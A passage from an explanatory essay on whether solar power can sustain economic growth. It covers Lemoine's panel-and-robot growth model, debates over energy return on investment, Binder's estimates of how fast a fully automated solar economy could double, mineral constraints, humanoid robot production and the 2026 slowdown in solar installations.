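The result of constant output per person assumes no technical progress. With progress elsewhere in the economy, incomes would rise as they do today. If output per person were shrinking, progress would first have to make up for the decline.

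The growth outcome is hard to take literally when it relies on substitution alone, because no factory can make panels from energy without machines. Lemoine gives no estimate of σ for panel-making, but he cites a noisy estimate of 0.42 for mining, well below 1. If panel factories are similar, more productive panels would protect an economy from energy shortages but wouldn't make it grow.

### Adding robots

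Lemoine's other route to growth replaces the workers instead of trying to do without them. Robots and energy make panels, and robots and energy also make robots:

dR/dt = A × B_R^κB × E_R^κE − wR

dB/dt = A_B × B_B^βB × E_B^βE − vB

B is the number of robots, of which B_R make panels and B_B make robots. E_R and E_B are the energy each job uses, A_B is the productivity of robot-making, and v is the fraction of robots that wears out each year. The exponents in each equation add up to 1, so doubling both robots and energy doubles the output of both factories. The elasticity of substitution is 1 throughout, which was not enough for growth when people made the panels.

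A small example shows why it is enough now. Let all the exponents be one-half, P and A_B both 0.2, and wear 1 percent a year. Half the robots make panels and half make robots. Each job gets 40 percent of the energy, which leaves 20 percent for everything else. If there are 100 units each of robots and energy, both grow by

0.2 × √(0.5 × 0.4) − 0.01 = 7.9 percent a year

Suppose there is four times as much energy as robots. Energy growth slows to 3.5 percent because panel factories are short of robots, while robot growth speeds up to 17 percent because energy is plentiful. The robots catch up, and both growth rates return to about 8 percent.

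If the panel factory has a fixed number of human workers, growth in energy again slows to 3.5 percent by the time energy has quadrupled. Because more energy doesn't produce more workers, growth keeps slowing and stops once energy supply is about 80 times its starting level. Growth lasts only when the loop produces everything it uses up. With robots, no input has to replace another, because all the inputs grow together.

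The loop still has to be productive enough. With all exponents at one-half, Lemoine's condition for lasting growth simplifies to

P × A_B > 4(ρ + w)(ρ + v)

so very good panels can make up for mediocre robots, and the reverse. The example passes easily, with 0.04 on the left and about 0.0025 on the right.

Lemoine notes that companies are already automating the manufacture and installation of panels, and quotes the manager of a Florida plant who boasted that it was perhaps the most automated factory in the state. This falls far short of what the model requires, which is robots that also build robots. In practice, the robots would also have to mine the quartz, make the glass and repair the machines. If people remained essential for even one of these steps, the supply of workers would again limit growth, though perhaps only after a very large expansion.

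### How much faster output would grow

Fast growth in energy adds surprisingly little to output in this model. The rest of the economy follows a Cobb-Douglas function, and capital again grows as fast as output in the long run. Per person, that gives

growth of output = growth of energy × energy's share / (energy's share + labour's share)

If energy's share is 5 percent and labour's is 60 percent, 8 percent annual growth in energy per person raises output per person by 8 × 0.05/0.65, or about 0.6 percent a year. In this case, robots make panels and more robots, but people still do the rest of the work. If machines took over so much of that work that labour's share fell to 5 percent, the same growth in energy would raise output per person by 4 percent a year. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the rest of the economy.

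In Lemoine's simulation of growth through substitution, with σ = 2, the growth rate is 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year. This follows from his formulas, in which energy per person grows at the rate m − ρ − w on the growth path. He sets P at twice the threshold, which makes m 5.4 percent, so energy per person grows by 3.4 percent a year and output per person by 0.23 percent. About 90 percent of all energy goes back into making panels.

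The choice of twice the threshold is arbitrary, so the simulated rate illustrates the mechanism but is a poor guide to how fast a real economy would grow. Data from the solar industry are a better guide to possible speeds. The result also depends on how long panels last. Lemoine sets w at 0.5 percent, the rate at which silicon panels lose output as they age, which leaves out panels that owners scrap. With a 25-year life, w would be about 4 percent and the threshold would rise from 0.109 to 0.244. The simulated panels, at 0.218, would fall below it, and output per person would stay constant.

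This growth is exponential, not hyperbolic. The feedback exponent is zero, and Lemoine's model has no finite-time singularity. The growth rate would rise only if panels or robots improved as the industry expanded.

There is some evidence that panels improve in this way. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, found that energy payback time has fallen by 15.7 percent with each doubling of cumulative production over the past 24 years. If energy were the only input and this trend continued, m would rise by 19 percent with each doubling, giving a feedback exponent of about 0.25. Growth would then be hyperbolic for a while. But payback time can't keep falling at this rate forever, because panels can't convert more than all the sunlight that hits them and melting silicon will always take some energy.

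Lemoine also assumes that sites for panels stay plentiful, and calls their scarcity a secondary concern for a long time. That may be reasonable for decades, but not for the 300 years he plots. With energy per person growing by 3.4 percent a year and population by 1 percent, total energy use would rise more than 500,000-fold over that period, while panels over most of the Earth could supply only about a thousand times present use. The usable area may be much smaller. Dupont, Koppelaar and Jeanmart argue in *Global available solar energy with physical constraints* that physical, technical and geographical limits greatly reduce the sunlight people can sustainably collect.

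If energy use has a ceiling, the feedback raises output to a higher level but doesn't make it grow indefinitely. If energy use grew 8 percent a year and population stayed constant, energy use would reach the thousandfold limit in 86 years, and output per person would by then be 70 percent higher. That is the same gain as in the standard model, because panels that reproduce themselves change how quickly the economy gets the energy, not how much the energy adds to output.

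Even that gain is probably too high, because Lemoine sets the elasticity at 1 outside the panel factory as well. At the lower values that most studies find, the long-run growth in his model would disappear.

### Is the energy return on solar power too low?

Many energy analysts have worried about the shrinking outcome instead, because they think solar panels return too little energy to support a modern economy. If EROI is the energy that a system delivers over its life divided by the energy invested in it, the share left for other uses is

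1 − 1/EROI

The share of energy left after subtracting the energy used to produce it is 95 percent at an EROI of 20, 90 percent at 10, 80 percent at 5 and only 50 percent at 2. Analysts call the steep drop at low values the *net energy cliff*, but they disagree on where it becomes dangerous. Lemoine lists proposals for the minimum EROI a society needs, ranging from 1.1 to 15. Lloyd-Hurwitz, Khandoker and Reedman (2025), in *A system-wide Energy Return on Investment (EROI) approach to Australia's renewables transition*, put the usual range at 3 to 10 but call the concept problematic and poorly quantified.

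Fast growth makes the problem worse because panels take energy to make before they produce any. An industry that grows by 30 percent a year with a payback time of one year uses energy equal to 30 percent of its panels' output. Some estimates around 2000 gave a payback time of 8 to 11 years. With payback times that long, an industry growing by 30 percent a year would have used more than twice as much energy as its panels produced.

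Payback times are now much shorter. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), the newest edition from Fraunhofer ISE, puts the payback time at about one year and the lifetime at about 20 years. The 2025 edition gives payback times of 1.1 years in northern Europe and 0.9 in the south for panels made in Europe, and says a system in Sicily returns twenty times the energy invested in it. In *What's the EROI of Solar?* (2015), the technology writer Ramez Naam responded to a paper that gave a very low estimate of solar power's EROI. He cited a review of 232 studies that found an average EROI of 11.6 for the most common type of panel.

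Lemoine uses a lower figure, 7.75, from Slameršak, Kallis and O'Neill (2022), *Energy requirements and carbon emissions for a low-carbon energy transition*. Much of the gap between 7.75 and 20 may come from a difference in units. In its payback times, Fraunhofer ISE counts each kilowatt-hour of solar electricity as the nearly three kilowatt-hours of fuel that power stations would burn to generate it. Without that conversion, a return of 20 becomes about 7.

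For panels that power their own production, the right ratio lies between seven and twenty. It stays at twenty if the factories run on electricity, because the same conversion applies to the electricity used and the electricity produced. It is closer to seven if the factories burn fuel for heat and electricity has to replace that heat unit for unit.

Comparisons with fossil fuels have the same problem. The IEA's solar power research programme warns in its guidelines against comparing the EROI of a fuel with that of electricity (IEA PVPS, 2021). It adds that a high EROI doesn't stop a fuel from running out.

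*Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by measuring useful energy. Fossil fuels return about 8.5 units of final energy for each unit invested, but only 3.5 units of useful energy. Less energy is lost when electricity is used, so a renewable source needs an energy return on investment (EROI) of only about 4.6 to match fossil fuels' useful return. Even the lowest solar estimate in the review they used is higher.

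The comparison may favour solar power a little, because the published solar studies can miss energy used far back in the supply chain. In one case, a fuller count raised energy use by 13 to 33 percent, which would lower an EROI of 7 to between 5.3 and 6.2. But the fossil figures leave out the energy needed to build rigs and refineries, which favours fossil fuels. Heating is a more serious exception, because solar power needs an EROI of 14.3 to match fossil fuels for low-temperature heat, compared with 2.4 for road transport.

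Storage lowers the EROI of a whole power system. If producing 100 units of solar electricity takes 10 units of energy, and the batteries that store part of it take 3 more, the EROI falls from 10 to 7.7. *Systemwide energy return on investment in a sustainable transition* (Sahin, Solomon and colleagues, 2024) includes the energy used for storage in nine scenarios for the world's power system up to 2050. EROI falls as the share of renewables rises, and falls faster in quicker transitions, but in all nine scenarios it stays above 10, which the paper treats as the upper edge of the cliff. Lloyd-Hurwitz and colleagues find that the EROI of Australia's electricity system stays at around 10 throughout its move to renewables.

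The total energy needed also looks manageable. *A key feedback loop* (Daehn, Allanore and Olivetti, 2024) estimates that building a low-carbon energy system would take up to 22 EJ a year, even without improvements in how industry makes the materials. Today's fossil fuel system uses about 38 EJ a year to run itself.

By these figures, a fully solar economy would be far from the shrinking outcome. If panels last 25 years and the population grows by 1 percent a year, the economy would have to build new panels equal to about 5 percent of its stock each year. With a payback time of one to three years, that would take 5 to 15 percent of its energy, or perhaps twice as much with generous storage. Output per person would start to shrink only as that share approached 100 percent.

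### Why EROI doesn't reveal the outcome

Lemoine finds that EROI alone doesn't show which of the three outcomes an economy is heading for. He uses an unusual definition:

EROI = 1 + yearly increase in energy supply / energy invested that year

The standard definition, as in *Emerging consensus on net energy paves the way*, covers a system's whole life instead of a single year. By Lemoine's measure, an economy with a constant energy supply has an EROI of exactly 1, however good its panels are. If energy only keeps pace with a population growing by 1 percent a year, EROI has to be above 1.01, which is where he places the cliff. His simulations give these results:

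| Simulated economy | Output per person | EROI by Lemoine's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, energy hard to replace, productive panels | Constant in the long run | Falls, but stays well above 1.01 |
| Solar, energy hard to replace, poor panels | Shrinks | Negative at first, never above about 0.25 |
| Solar, energy easy to replace, very productive panels | Grows 0.2–0.3% a year | High at first, then falls to about 1.05 |
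| Oil, energy hard to replace, poor wells | Shrinks 0.03% a year | Small and falling, but above 1.01 |

The solar economy that grows forever ends up with an EROI just above the net energy cliff. Energy is so abundant there that panel factories use much more of it in place of other inputs, which lowers the return on each unit of energy. The oil economy is also above the cliff, yet its output per person is shrinking. When energy substitutes easily for other inputs and output per person is constant, making panels more productive lowers EROI because factories then use more energy.

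The unusual definition also causes a problem when Lemoine fits his model to data. He sets his yearly measure equal to the published lifetime figure of 7.75. With a population growing by 1 percent a year, this implies that the economy puts only 0.15 percent of its energy back into panels. A steady system with a lifetime EROI of 7.75 would put back about 13 percent. The mismatch doesn't affect the thresholds or the three outcomes, but his calibration can't show which outcome today's solar industry is closest to. The answer depends heavily on how far panels can be made without human labour, which neither definition of EROI measures.

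## How fast could an automated economy grow on solar power?

If machines did all the work in mining, manufacturing and construction, including making more machines, the economy could grow as fast as it could build more mines, factories and power plants. Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* that such an economy could double in about seven months on fossil fuels, but would need about 17 months on present-day solar panels. Much lighter panels might allow far faster growth, but nobody has built them yet.

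### Input-output tables and the von Neumann rate

An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry, such as the electricity and ore that aluminium smelters use or the aluminium that goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out. Binder uses American tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 sectors.

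If x is the list of what all the sectors produce in a year, and nobody consumes anything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is what the sectors use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. The highest g that all the sectors can sustain together is called the von Neumann growth rate.

A toy economy with only two sectors, power and machines, shows how this works. Making a machine takes half a unit of power. Supplying one unit of power a year takes two machines (panels count as machines here), and making one machine a year takes one machine. Nothing wears out. If the economy has 200 machines, it can put 100 of them into power plants, which supply 50 units of power, and 100 into factories, which use that power to make 100 new machines. The growth rate is

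g = 1 / (0.5 × 2 + 1) = 0.5 a year

These rates compound continuously, so the economy doubles in 1.4 years.

A sector's payback time is how long it takes to produce enough of its own product to replace its capital, counting what its suppliers use. One unit of yearly power capacity takes two machines, and making those machines takes one unit of power, so power has a payback time of one year. A machine factory also replaces itself in a year. Either sector could grow at a rate of 1 per year if it supplied only itself. Together they grow at half that rate because each must also supply the other's growth.

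A payback time of T years therefore limits the whole economy to a growth rate of 1/T, and the actual rate is usually lower. Improving one sector also has diminishing returns. If power plants needed 90 percent fewer machines, the toy economy would grow at 0.91 a year instead of 0.5, and if they needed none, it would grow at 1.

### Today's methods without today's workers

The first part of the series assumes 2017 technology, except that machines replace human workers. It assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to make. The robot would work almost nonstop at the equivalent of $30 an hour, produce about $260,000 of value a year, and pay for itself in six weeks. A computer server that replaces more than a hundred office workers would pay for itself in about a week, though the computing power needed to match a person is uncertain by four orders of magnitude.

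| What the calculation includes | Highest growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present operating hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Factories running day and night, with the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| The same, with construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

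The cost of robots matters little. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in about two years at present operating hours. Data from other rich countries give similar results. A coarser version of the method gives a rate of 0.54 for the United States, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France.

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries for fast growth, with far more machinery, metals and construction than today's. Binder's second part estimates how long today's economy would take to reach that mix. Machinery and metal output could double within months, because today's economy makes so little of them compared with what fast growth needs. Energy production would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. Investors could start the process by diverting a small share of the existing economy. In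 a simple version of the model where the new robot sector reinvests everything it makes, diverting 13 percent of GDP doubles total output in about five years, and diverting 0.1 percent doubles it in about twelve.

The third part allows production methods to change, but only to ones that exist or have existed. An economy without human workers needs no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Removing those raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, with construction delays counted. Binder trusts this change most. He also considers cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and older production methods, some dating from 1947, that used more workers and fewer machines. Those methods fell out of use as wages rose, but cheap robot labour might make them worthwhile again. His central estimate for all the changes is growth of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This is much less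 certain than the estimates in the first part because it relies on engineering guesses about how much cheaper each type of equipment could become.

### Why present-day solar panels slow growth down

Binder's fourth part, on energy, starts from a fully automated economy with round-the-clock factories, no offices and no construction delays. This economy could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year on today's mix of fuels, but at 0.48 if electricity from utility-scale solar panels replaced the fossil fuels.

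| Sector | Payback time, today's energy | Payback time, solar |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

A gas-fired power station is cheap to build and receives its fuel as it runs, whereas a solar farm needs almost all of its energy up front and returns it over 25 years or more. This makes solar an excellent investment when the economy grows slowly but a poor one when it grows fast. At a growth rate of 0.48 a year, the economy would grow more than 150,000-fold during a panel's 25-year life, so the panel's output in its later years would hardly matter.

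The payback time of the economy as a whole is roughly the reciprocal of its growth rate. For the solar economy, it is 2.1 years. Binder finds that if energy were free, the fossil economy's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, a payback time of 0.67 years. So everything other than energy accounts for about 0.67 years, fossil energy adds 0.2, and solar energy adds 1.4. Better solar panels could therefore almost triple the growth rate of an automated solar economy, from 0.48 to nearly 1.5. Growing faster than that would require improvements in the rest of industry, because with today's methods in all the other sectors, even free energy wouldn't let the economy double in less than about five and a half months.

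In the model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, fossil fuels allow faster growth than solar power, but for less time. According to the paper, building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

The first part of the series includes a similar comparison for an economy that still has its offices. The growth rate is 0.45 a year using solar panels and four-hour batteries at the costs expected for 2030, compared with 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.79 for fossil fuels. Binder has since agreed that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is probably too high.

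### A panel built to last one year

If long life is nearly worthless in a fast-growing economy, engineers could design panels that take as little energy as possible to make. Binder sketches such a system with help from Anthropic's Claude models. Its panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over fields, which machines unroll on the ground and staple down. The film contains two layers of perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers can deposit in layers half a micrometre thick. It weighs about 0.1 kilograms per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel, and only has to last a year.

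A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make and supplies an average of 40 watts. It would return its own energy in

4,100,000 joules / 40 watts ≈ 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days

The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the panels do. If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres and some of it has to be stored for the night, the system takes 10.4 days to produce the energy used to build it: 1.8 days for the panels (including extra ones to charge the batteries), 6.6 for cables, converters and transmission lines, and 2 for batteries. An economy that put all its energy back into such systems could grow at a rate of about 35 per year, doubling about once a week.

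Binder then makes two corrections, the first of which is for waiting. Refining copper or smelting aluminium uses energy days before the finished system produces any power, and in a fast-growing economy energy used earlier is worth more. Energy used L days early counts exp(rL) times as much, where r is the growth rate per day. The average wait is 2.4 days even if robots work without pause and every factory is next door to its suppliers. Much of the wait comes from installation, since a solar field that the robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. Waiting lowers the growth rate from 35 to 29 a year.

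The second correction is for the factories. An aluminium smelting cell contains about 2.6 terajoules of embodied energy (the energy that went into making it) and turns out metal embodying about 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even in 16 days. Over a normal working life that cost is negligible. But if the economy doubles every two weeks, most smelting cells are only a few weeks old and have had little time to earn it back. When a step takes tᵢ days' worth of direct energy and its plant breaks even in bᵢ days, the true cost of the step is tᵢ(1 + bᵢr). Adding up all the steps gives

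1 = Tr + Cr²

where T is 10.4 days and C, the sum of every tᵢ × bᵢ, is 154 square days. Smelting aluminium contributes 46 of the 154. The solution is r = 0.054 a day, or 20 a year.

| What the calculation includes (1,000 km, with storage) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct energy only | 35 | 7 days |
| Direct energy and waiting | 29 | 9 days |
| Direct energy and factories | 20 | 13 days |
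| Direct energy, factories and all waiting | 16 | 16 days |
| Direct energy and factories as capital-heavy as today's | 7.8 | 32 days |

Without the long transmission lines, the system with storage could double in about 10 days. With up to 12 days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain, doubling could take up to about a month. Even if many of these estimates are wrong, the design would still reproduce much faster than today's solar farms.

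It is less clear whether the design would work at all. The best perovskite cells of this type have reached an efficiency of 28 percent in the laboratory, and the design assumes 25 percent from a cheap film that survives a year of sun, rain and wind. Its batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 percent of the energy, and they rely on a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, not a year. Claude also estimated the weight of each factory and how long it would take to build. Such assumptions and estimates are a sensible way to explore a physical limit, but they are much weaker evidence than a pilot plant would be.

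The 16-day figure is also an upper bound on speed because it assumes that all the energy goes into making more energy systems, and it includes the factories that build those systems but not the machines that make the factories' equipment. If those machines take longer to reproduce, growth slows to their pace. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains that are hard to analyse from basic physics.

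### Enough minerals for how many panels?

The thin design uses little material per watt, but some of its ingredients are scarce. The table gives the amounts needed, in millions of tonnes. The first column is for a power output close to present world energy use. Generating 6,000 terawatts would require covering all the world's land with panels.

| Mineral | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Known reserves |
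|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |

Caesium reserves would run out at about 60 terawatts and iodine reserves at about 70, only three or four times present energy use. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Caesium is harder to find elsewhere, but the design uses it only in the perovskite layer, and Binder expects that other recipes could work without it. Tin and nickel reserves would last to about 500 terawatts and copper reserves to about 1,100.

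Reserves are only the deposits that companies can mine profitably today, so they understate what is available. Copper reserves are just under a billion tonnes, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites estimates of 5 to 6 billion tonnes including undiscovered deposits, which would be about enough for the whole land surface. Lower-grade ore takes more digging and equipment. For copper, an economy ten times as large might need about 3.3 times as much mining capital per tonne. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Mining is also a small part of the economy, so costlier metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

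The mineral table covers only building the system once. If panels last a year, then once growth slowed, replacing them would take the same tonnage every year unless nearly all of it was recycled. Recycling half a micrometre of perovskite from between two sheets of plastic may be harder than mining the ingredients. A civilisation that had finished expanding would probably return to durable panels.

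### A constant rate unless technology improves

Von Neumann growth is fast, but its rate doesn't rise. The rate depends on how much steel, power and machinery each sector needs per unit of output, and those quantities don't change when the economy doubles. The feedback exponent is therefore zero, as in Lemoine's model of robots and panels, and depletion can only slow growth.

For the growth rate to rise, payback times have to fall as the economy grows. In the solar industry, they have fallen by 15.7 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. At that pace, going from a payback time of one year to ten days would take about 21 doublings, but solar output can double only 14 times from today's level before it reaches 6,000 terawatts and the land is full. Ordinary manufacturing experience would therefore cut the payback time to about a month by then. Reaching the ten-day system before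 the land is full would take deliberate research, and a sustained acceleration would need the kind of feedback from AI research that growth theorists model.

Any acceleration would also end soon by historical standards. Growing from today's 20 terawatts to 6,000, a 300-fold increase, would take 12 years at a growth rate of 0.48 a year, and just over four months if the energy supply doubled every 16 days.

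Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe an acceleration of this kind. They expect AI-directed human labor to come first, followed by fully autonomous robot factories and then machines built at the scale of molecules. They estimate that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year, which is close to Binder's result for the whole economy. Nanotechnology might eventually reproduce in days or weeks.

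They also argue that this industrial growth would start later than the acceleration in AI and run more slowly. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. They think robot technology improves more slowly than either.

The two estimates differ in what limits growth. In Binder's model, a robot repays its cost in six weeks, so robots don't seriously constrain growth, and the slowest sector on solar power is electricity. If he is right, improving robots alone would soon stop speeding up growth. His fourth part suggests that nanotechnology would not easily overcome the energy limit. Tiny machines that had to store power overnight and send it across a country would still take weeks to double. If they collected and used sunlight on the spot, they might double in several days. Algae can double in a few hours, but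 they can't generate electricity or bear structural loads.

### Would anyone actually grow this fast?

Most of the objections concern things the tables leave out. Some readers of the series think advanced computer chips would be the real bottleneck, because they depend on a complex supply chain with long lead times. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, so even a large rise in their cost would make little difference. This addresses cost better than lead times, since the first few doublings could still be slow if chip-making machinery takes years to expand at any price. Binder has acknowledged that his sectors may be too broad to show such a bottleneck.

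A shortage of robot parts would slow the start of an industrial expansion by a few years but wouldn't prevent it. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that the first parts to run out would be precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. World production would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoid robots a year. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

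Construction delays reduce the growth rate more when growth is faster. With no delays, the growth rate in Binder's first part is 0.79 a year. If every structure came into use a year after the builders paid for its materials, the rate would be 0.60, and with a two-year delay it would be 0.49. Permits and lawsuits could easily cause delays that long.

Owners may also prefer to consume more and invest less. If they reinvest half of net output instead of all of it, the growth rate halves. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts the doubling time in that case at 20 months. A solar economy that could grow at up to 0.48 a year with full reinvestment would take at least about 2.9 years to double if its owners reinvested half. Binder argues that competition would keep reinvestment high, since after two years a country that reinvested everything would have more than twice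 the industry of one that reinvested half.

The competition argument is strongest for armies and weakest for consumer goods. One reader asked who would buy all the products if output doubled every month, and another answered that countries might use the output for an arms race or a vast ideological project. Both are possible, but either would be a departure from today's economy, in which firms build factories because they expect customers. If people's demand for goods is limited, physical output could flatten long before the economy reaches its technical limits.

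Governments could also ban an automated economy. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely, because such an economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would become far richer than its neighbours. But only a few countries can make advanced chips, which gives their governments considerable power over other countries. The American government briefly placed export controls on one of Anthropic's models in 2026, days after its release, so at least one government can act quickly.

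The assumption of full automation matters more than any of these. Binder argues that a few tasks machines couldn't do would make little difference. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twenty-fold before labour ran short. That growth would take about six years on solar power, by which time machines might be able to do the last task too. This is a good reply if most people can learn the remaining work, but a weaker one if the work needs rare skills or if the tasks that resist automation are spread through every factory and mine.

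The calculations also don't estimate how probable full automation is. The person who reposted the podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) on a discussion forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

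The explosion, if it happened, would be in physical output. Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP because prices would change drastically. A hundred times as much steel and electricity might be worth only a few times as much to its owners.

### Robotics in late 2026

Robots are still far from doing all physical work, though current ones can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. Binder says that current AI systems are not close to doing everything people can, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He expects robots to follow quickly once AI can do all remote work, since people have long done skilled jobs through remote-controlled machines.

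Sales of humanoid robots are growing fast from a tiny base. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Most of the recent growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops, not from factories. The count is uncertain. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes another industry body's figure of more than 40,000 and reports that manufacturers are testing the robots on factory lines.

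Tesla has the most ambitious plans, with a planned capacity of a million Optimus humanoid robots a year at its first production line, in Fremont, California. According to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, production started in October, but Tesla gave no output figures. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the robot's hands, durability and AI still need work. Hands may matter less than Tesla's difficulties suggest, because factories could redesign their processes around simpler tools, but that also takes time.

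In Binder's transition model, more than 20 million robots are at work about four years after full automation begins. Most of the humanoids sold so far can't do much useful work, as Denain and Rivière point out, and buyers want them mainly for research or publicity. Robotic arms, which have done useful factory work for decades, are probably a better guide to present industrial demand. Manufacturers made about 570,000 of them in 2025, and at the recent pace annual production doubles only every eight years.

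## Evidence: is the spread of solar power slowing?

A solar-powered industrial expansion would need the number of panels to double many more times. In 2026 the world will probably install fewer panels than in 2025, which would be the first drop in years. Total capacity is still growing by about a fifth a year, and most of the drop comes from one change in Chinese policy. But that change exposed developers to a problem that gets worse as solar power spreads. Panels in the same region all produce electricity at the same time of day, so each new panel lowers the value of the others' electricity.

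### Installations in 2025 and 2026

SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026), an industry association's yearly count, puts installations in 2025 at a record 664 GW and forecasts 612 GW for 2026.

| Year | Added (GW) | Change in additions | Capacity at end of year (TW) | Growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 452 | +85% | 1.6 | 38% |
| 2024 | 595 | +32% | 2.2 | 36% |
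| 2025 | 664 | +12% | 2.9 | 30% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 612 | −8% | 3.5 | 21% |

The capacity figures other than 2.9 TW come from adding or subtracting each year's installations, which ignores the few panels that owners scrapped.

Other counts differ by more than the expected fall. For 2025, the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives just over 600 GW. The International Renewable Energy Agency counts 511 GW, according to pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026). The IEA's solar research programme counts nearly 698 GW, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026). Part of the gap arises because some counts use the direct current (DC) rating of the panels and others use the alternating current (AC) rating of the inverters that connect them to the grid, which is usually lower. China's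 additions in 2025 were 315 GW in official AC figures but nearly 370 GW in the IEA's.

The forecasters agree that solar installations will fall in 2026. *Solar Set to Rule World's Power Supply* (Gombar, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) expects 640 GW, down from over 650. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the IEA expects additions of all renewables to fall by 11 percent. SolarPower Europe and BNEF call the fall in solar installations the first in two decades, but *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (Power Technology, 2026) calls it the first since 2018, another year in which China cut its support for solar power. Annual installations have grown several-fold since 2018.

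The fall may be larger than these forecasts suggest. China installed 110.83 GW in the first nine months of 2026 (*Chinas Photovoltaik-Zubau sinkt in den ersten drei Quartalen 2026 um 54 Prozent*, 2026) and 12.86 GW in October (*Chinese PV Industry Brief*, 2026). That is about half of the 252.87 GW it installed in the same ten months of 2025 (*Chinese PV Industry Brief*, 2025). If November and December match last year's 62 GW, China's installations will fall 41 percent for the year, not the 24 percent SolarPower Europe expected. Applying the 41 percent drop to SolarPower Europe's figures, and keeping its forecast that installations elsewhere will grow by 40 GW, gives about 550 GW worldwide, 17 percent less than in 2025.

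### Why China slowed down

Until June 2025, Chinese solar farms received a guaranteed price for their power. Under the new system, a limited amount of new capacity gets a fixed but much lower price, and other projects have to find their own buyers. Developers rushed to finish before the deadline. They installed 93 GW in May 2025 and only 14 GW in June (Patel 2026, in *Chart*). Comparisons with early 2025 therefore make the slump look worse than it is.

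The rush is only part of the explanation. Bernreuter Research's *Solar demand in China slightly recovers after slump in spring* (2026) finds that installations since the reform have been well below even those of 2023 and 2024. An energy consultant quoted by Patel says that demand hasn't disappeared, and that developers and banks are still working out how to finance projects without guaranteed revenue. Some evidence supports this view. October's installations were slightly higher than a year earlier, and China's exports of solar cells in April were up 60 percent.

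China's total solar capacity reached 1.33 TW at the end of October, 16.3 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). It had grown by 43.8 percent in the year before that.

Policy explains the timing of the slump, but the old guarantee also shielded developers from the low value of midday power. Now that they sell at market prices, they have a reason to stop building when those prices fall too low.

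### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

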